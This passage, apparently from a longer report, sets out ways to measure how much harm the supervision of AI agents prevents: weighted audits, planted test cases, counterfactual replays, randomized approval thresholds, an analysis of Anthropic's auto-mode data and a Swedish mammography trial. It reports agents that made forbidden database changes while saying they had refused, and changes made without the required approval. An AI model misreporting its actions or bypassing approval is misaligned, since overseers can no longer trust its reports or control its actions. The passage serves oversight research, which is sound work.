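The company can get more from its checks by concentrating them on risky actions. If 0.8% of the unescalated actions are irreversible, there are about 800 of them, and a random sample of 1,000 would include only eight. With the same effort, the company could check all 800 and 200 of the rest, and learn far more about serious harm. Each harmful action found among the 800 would count once, but any found among the rest would count about 490 times, because only one in 490 was checked. Gibbs and colleagues use the same kind of weighting. The company should keep some checks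 for actions its software labels reversible, since the software may be wrong about some of them.

More analysis of the 500 escalated actions can't replace these checks. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) makes the standard statistical argument that no calculation on audit data can distinguish two situations that would produce the same data. A company with 199 misses and a company with none could have the same 20 catches in their records. Fresh evidence helps only if the sampling is sound, because the company learns nothing about any group of agents that the checks leave out.

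The checker also has to be able to see the harm. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) compared databases before and after each run instead of relying on what agents wrote. Models from one family sometimes made a forbidden change while saying they had refused. A reviewer who read only the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal. For the database job, a checker should compare the list of tables before and after the agent's work and ask the owners about any missing tables. If checkers recognise only half of the harmful actions they see, the company's count of misses rises from 199 to 398 and its catch rate falls to about 5%.

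### Planted test cases

Random checks find few harmful actions, so they provide little evidence of how well a supervisor recognises one. A company can test this by planting harmful actions among those the supervisor reviews. Airports test security officers this way with threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag and records whether the officer reports it. At many airports, officers who fall below a minimum hit rate have to retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again.

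In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found a hit rate of 88% at one European airport. They then asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the altered scans. After adjusting for the mix of scans in the sample, they found that 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lie at an odd angle. Others showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. If officers caught all the unrealistic ones, an overall hit rate of 88% would mean that they caught only 82% of the realistic ones.

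Planted cases also change the work. Airports use them partly to make threats less rare, which helps officers notice them, and to give officers feedback that real threats almost never provide. The hit rate therefore describes people who are tested regularly, and a company that stopped testing its supervisors couldn't assume they would keep catching as much.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers used one planted command per session. A company could do the same in everyday work by changing the text of an approval request and blocking the command even if the supervisor approves it. It should also feed planted actions to the trigger. If the trigger flags 60% of them and the supervisor refuses 17% of those flagged, together they stop only about 10% of the planted actions. If the supervisor refuses 17 of 100 planted requests, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 26%,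 so the company needs a fairly large number of cases to notice a change.

A planted case can test only for harm that somebody has thought of. Supervisors who refuse every planted command to erase a live database might still approve deleting the invoices. To get more realistic cases, the company could use past incidents or ask each department which loss would hurt it most. Past records alone are not enough, because they contain only situations that have already come up. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) warns that even seemingly comprehensive logs can have blind spots, and proposes testing agents selectively in those blind spots.

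Planted cases also don't show how much real harm there is. A supervisor who catches 90% of them may have prevented a lot of harm or none, depending on what the agents actually tried to do.

### Replaying a run with and without the intervention

When a supervisor refuses an action, the loss prevented depends on what would have happened otherwise, since the agent might have corrected itself. A reviewer can guess from the record, but *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that a finished record isn't enough to distinguish the cause of a failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. The paper proposes restoring the agent's situation at the point in question, changing one thing and letting the agent continue.

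Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a test that does this for agents in the simulated back office of an online shop. It works as follows:

1. The software repeats the recorded actions up to the chosen step and confirms that every result matches the original exactly.
2. It replaces the agent's next action with the supervisor's, then lets the agent continue alone. It does this five times.
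3. It repeats the procedure five times with the agent's original action. This is the placebo.
4. It subtracts the success rate in step 3 from the success rate in step 2.

If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the intervention and one of five with a placebo instead, the intervention raised the success rate by 60 percentage points. Without the placebo runs, the supervisor would get credit for the full 80% success rate.

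Canale and Soulis had five AI models supervise 87 runs, of which 62 had originally failed and 25 had succeeded. The supervisor saw each irreversible action, such as a refund, before it took effect, but didn't know how the run would end. It could replace one action per run. Each intervention carried a five-point penalty, so an unnecessary one lowered the score. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing a run when it could read the whole record and knew that the run had failed. As a live supervisor, it was the weakest of the five and scored 14.5 points lower than it had on the same runs with the full record. The supervisors were all AI models, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a person who explains past incidents well will also prevent future ones.

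To evaluate supervision, a company would measure the size of the loss instead of the success rate. Suppose it replays the refused invoice deletion on a copy of the database, ten times without the refusal and ten times with it. Without the refusal, the agent deletes the table seven times and archives it three times. With the refusal, it overwrites the rows once and leaves them alone nine times. If losing the invoices costs $50,000, the refusal prevented an average loss of 0.7 × $50,000 − 0.1 × $50,000, or $30,000.

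One replay in each condition would not be enough. As *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains, an agent's choices are partly random, so an intervention leads to a range of outcomes. Outcomes also varied when Khurdi ran nine models repeatedly on 20 business tasks, 2,128 runs in total. In the tests he planned in advance for three of the models, no task caused damage on every run. Claude Opus 4.6 made a change without the required approval in 5 of 32 runs of one task, so a single run would have looked clean 84% of the time. Even 16 clean runs in a row are compatible with a damage rate of up to about 21%.

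Replays can also differ from the original run in ways that are easy to miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved an environment at 24 points and restored each one five times. The restored copies agreed with one another at all 24 points, but they differed from the original run at nine points when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copy left out the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers, and including it removed the differences. A company should therefore first replay a run unchanged and compare it with the original.

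This method suits work in a sandbox, where software can restore everything the agent touched. Software can't undo the effect of a mistaken email on a customer. The method also starts from an action somebody has picked out, so it can measure what a known intervention achieved, but it won't find consequential actions that interventions missed unless the company also replays actions chosen at random.

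### Varying the threshold at random

A company may also want to know whether its supervisors should step in more often. If it lowers the threshold for stepping in in March and compares March with February, any difference may be due to a change in the agents' tasks. Choosing the threshold at random avoids this problem.

In Gibbs and colleagues' basic method, software gives each decision a confidence score and sends an expert every decision that scores below a threshold, plus a small random share *γ* of the rest. The company chooses what share of errors it will allow to go undetected. Each error the expert finds in an ordinary review lowers the threshold slightly. Each error found in a random check raises it a lot, because that error represents many others that nobody checked. With a target of 10% and random checks of 1%, an error found in a random check moves the threshold 890 times as far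 as one found in an ordinary review.

They prove that the share of errors that escape will differ from the target by at most

(1/*η* + 1/*γ*) ÷ *n*,

where *η* sets how fast the threshold moves and *n* is the expected number of errors. The proof needs no assumption about the quality of the confidence scores, which is a great advantage with agents that misjudge their own accuracy. But the guarantee is weak when errors are rare. If *η* and *γ* are both 0.01 and there are 219 errors, it promises only that the result will be within 91 percentage points of the target. Getting within five points would take 4,000 errors. In the two safety datasets that Gibbs and colleagues used, 21% and 30% of the cases were errors, far more than among most agents' actions. The method also assumes that the expert is always right, which the results with paid testers make hard to accept.

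A second version draws the threshold at random for each decision. Some decisions that would usually pass then get a review, and the company can estimate what a stricter or looser threshold would have caught.

To measure the loss averted, the company could randomly assign whole projects to a strict or a loose approval threshold and compare their losses later. If it assigned single actions instead, the extra requests from the strict threshold would tire the supervisor, who would then catch less under the loose one too. For the same reason, each supervisor should work with only one threshold during the trial. The company should vary the threshold only where it is unsure which is better, and keep mandatory approval for actions such as deleting a live database.

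Such a trial must be large because serious harm is rare. Suppose the strict threshold reduces serious harm from two in every 1,000 tasks to one. The trial would need about 23,500 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if tasks in the same project tend to go wrong together. It would also show only how the two thresholds compare. If neither threshold leads a supervisor to look at old invoices, the agent will lose them equally often in both groups.

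### Anthropic's comparison of real sessions

Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with auto mode is the closest thing to a test of averted harm in everyday use. It covers Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data and that its safety software had flagged for review. Using the severity and explicitness scales described earlier, a model classified 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode as involving serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other level of severity.

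These sessions involved real projects, so they usefully complement the experiment with paid testers. The gap is large, but it may have little to do with how well each method stops harmful actions.

Users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval when a mistake would be serious, as the engineer at Gusto does for live infrastructure. If people use auto mode more for scratch projects, which have no live database to damage, it could have the lower rate even if it were no better at catching mistakes. The bias could also run the other way if careful people preferred manual approval and gave their agents clearer instructions.

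Comparing only flagged sessions also ignores how often the safety software flags sessions in each mode. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the software flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 in auto mode. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 flagged manual sessions and 72 flagged auto mode sessions, making it slightly more frequent per session in auto mode. The real numbers may be very different, but Anthropic did not publish how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Both figures also omit harm that the software failed to flag.

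The grading adds further uncertainty because the model that did it may overlook the same kinds of harm as the agent and the classifier, especially if it comes from the same company. It also had to decide how explicitly a user had asked for an action, and auto mode's classifier made most of its mistakes on that judgment in Anthropic's earlier tests.

The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode prevents more harm than manual approval, and it can't show what share of the avoidable loss either one prevents. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it could have learned more by first changing the default for a random half of accounts and comparing all the harm in the two halves, including accounts whose users switched back.

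### What a breast cancer trial did differently

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening is an example of a stronger test. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, although the vast majority of women screened don't have cancer. The trial tested whether AI could direct some of the radiologists' attention to the women at highest risk. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main results for about 106,000 women.

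In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a computer randomly assigned each woman, after her mammogram, to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans scored 8 or higher. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read, so nobody could choose the easier group.

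The scores directed the radiologists' attention well. Of the 244 cancers that the radiologists found in the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 208 were in the roughly 7% of women with a score of 10. Six were in the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7.

That alone would not show how many cancers they missed, so the trial followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. The table combines these results with the counts in Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*. The numbers of interval cancers are calculated from the published rates.

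| | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI support found a larger share of the cancers with 44% fewer readings. False alarms were no more common, since 98.5% of women without cancer got a clear result in both groups. The evidence on misses is less decisive, because the rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI support but the plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This result meets the trial's preset standard for accepting AI support, which allowed at most 20% more interval cancers.

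Random assignment avoids the main weakness of Anthropic's comparison, because neither the women nor their doctors chose the method. The follow-up counted cancers among all the women, including those whose scans had looked harmless, which avoids the other weakness.

An interval cancer, one diagnosed between screenings, isn't always a screening mistake. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Others may have been invisible or not yet there. Supervisors of agents likewise can't prevent every loss, and a company should exclude from its calculation any harm that nobody could have foreseen from the evidence at the time.

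Finding more cancers also doesn't necessarily prevent more deaths, because some of the additional cancers might never have made the woman ill. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three main reports measured breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of such harmless cancers. In terms of supervision, the trial measured the catch rate well but not the share of avoidable loss.

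A company with enough agents could run a similar trial by randomly assigning projects to two forms of supervision. In one, a person would approve every action that changes something. In the other, software would score the actions and a person would review only the riskiest, with a second person also reviewing any of those that can't be undone. The second form would leave some actions unreviewed by a person, whereas at least one radiologist read every scan in the Swedish trial. The company should count each project's results in its original group, even if the team later changes its settings.

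It would then have to look equally hard for losses in both groups, for example by tracking requests to restore data, complaints from other departments and changes that somebody later reversed. Otherwise, the group with closer supervision might seem to have more harm only because people noticed more of it. The search should also last long enough for slow losses to appear. The accountants might not open the invoice table until the tax audit, so if the search ended after a month, deleting the table would seem harmless.
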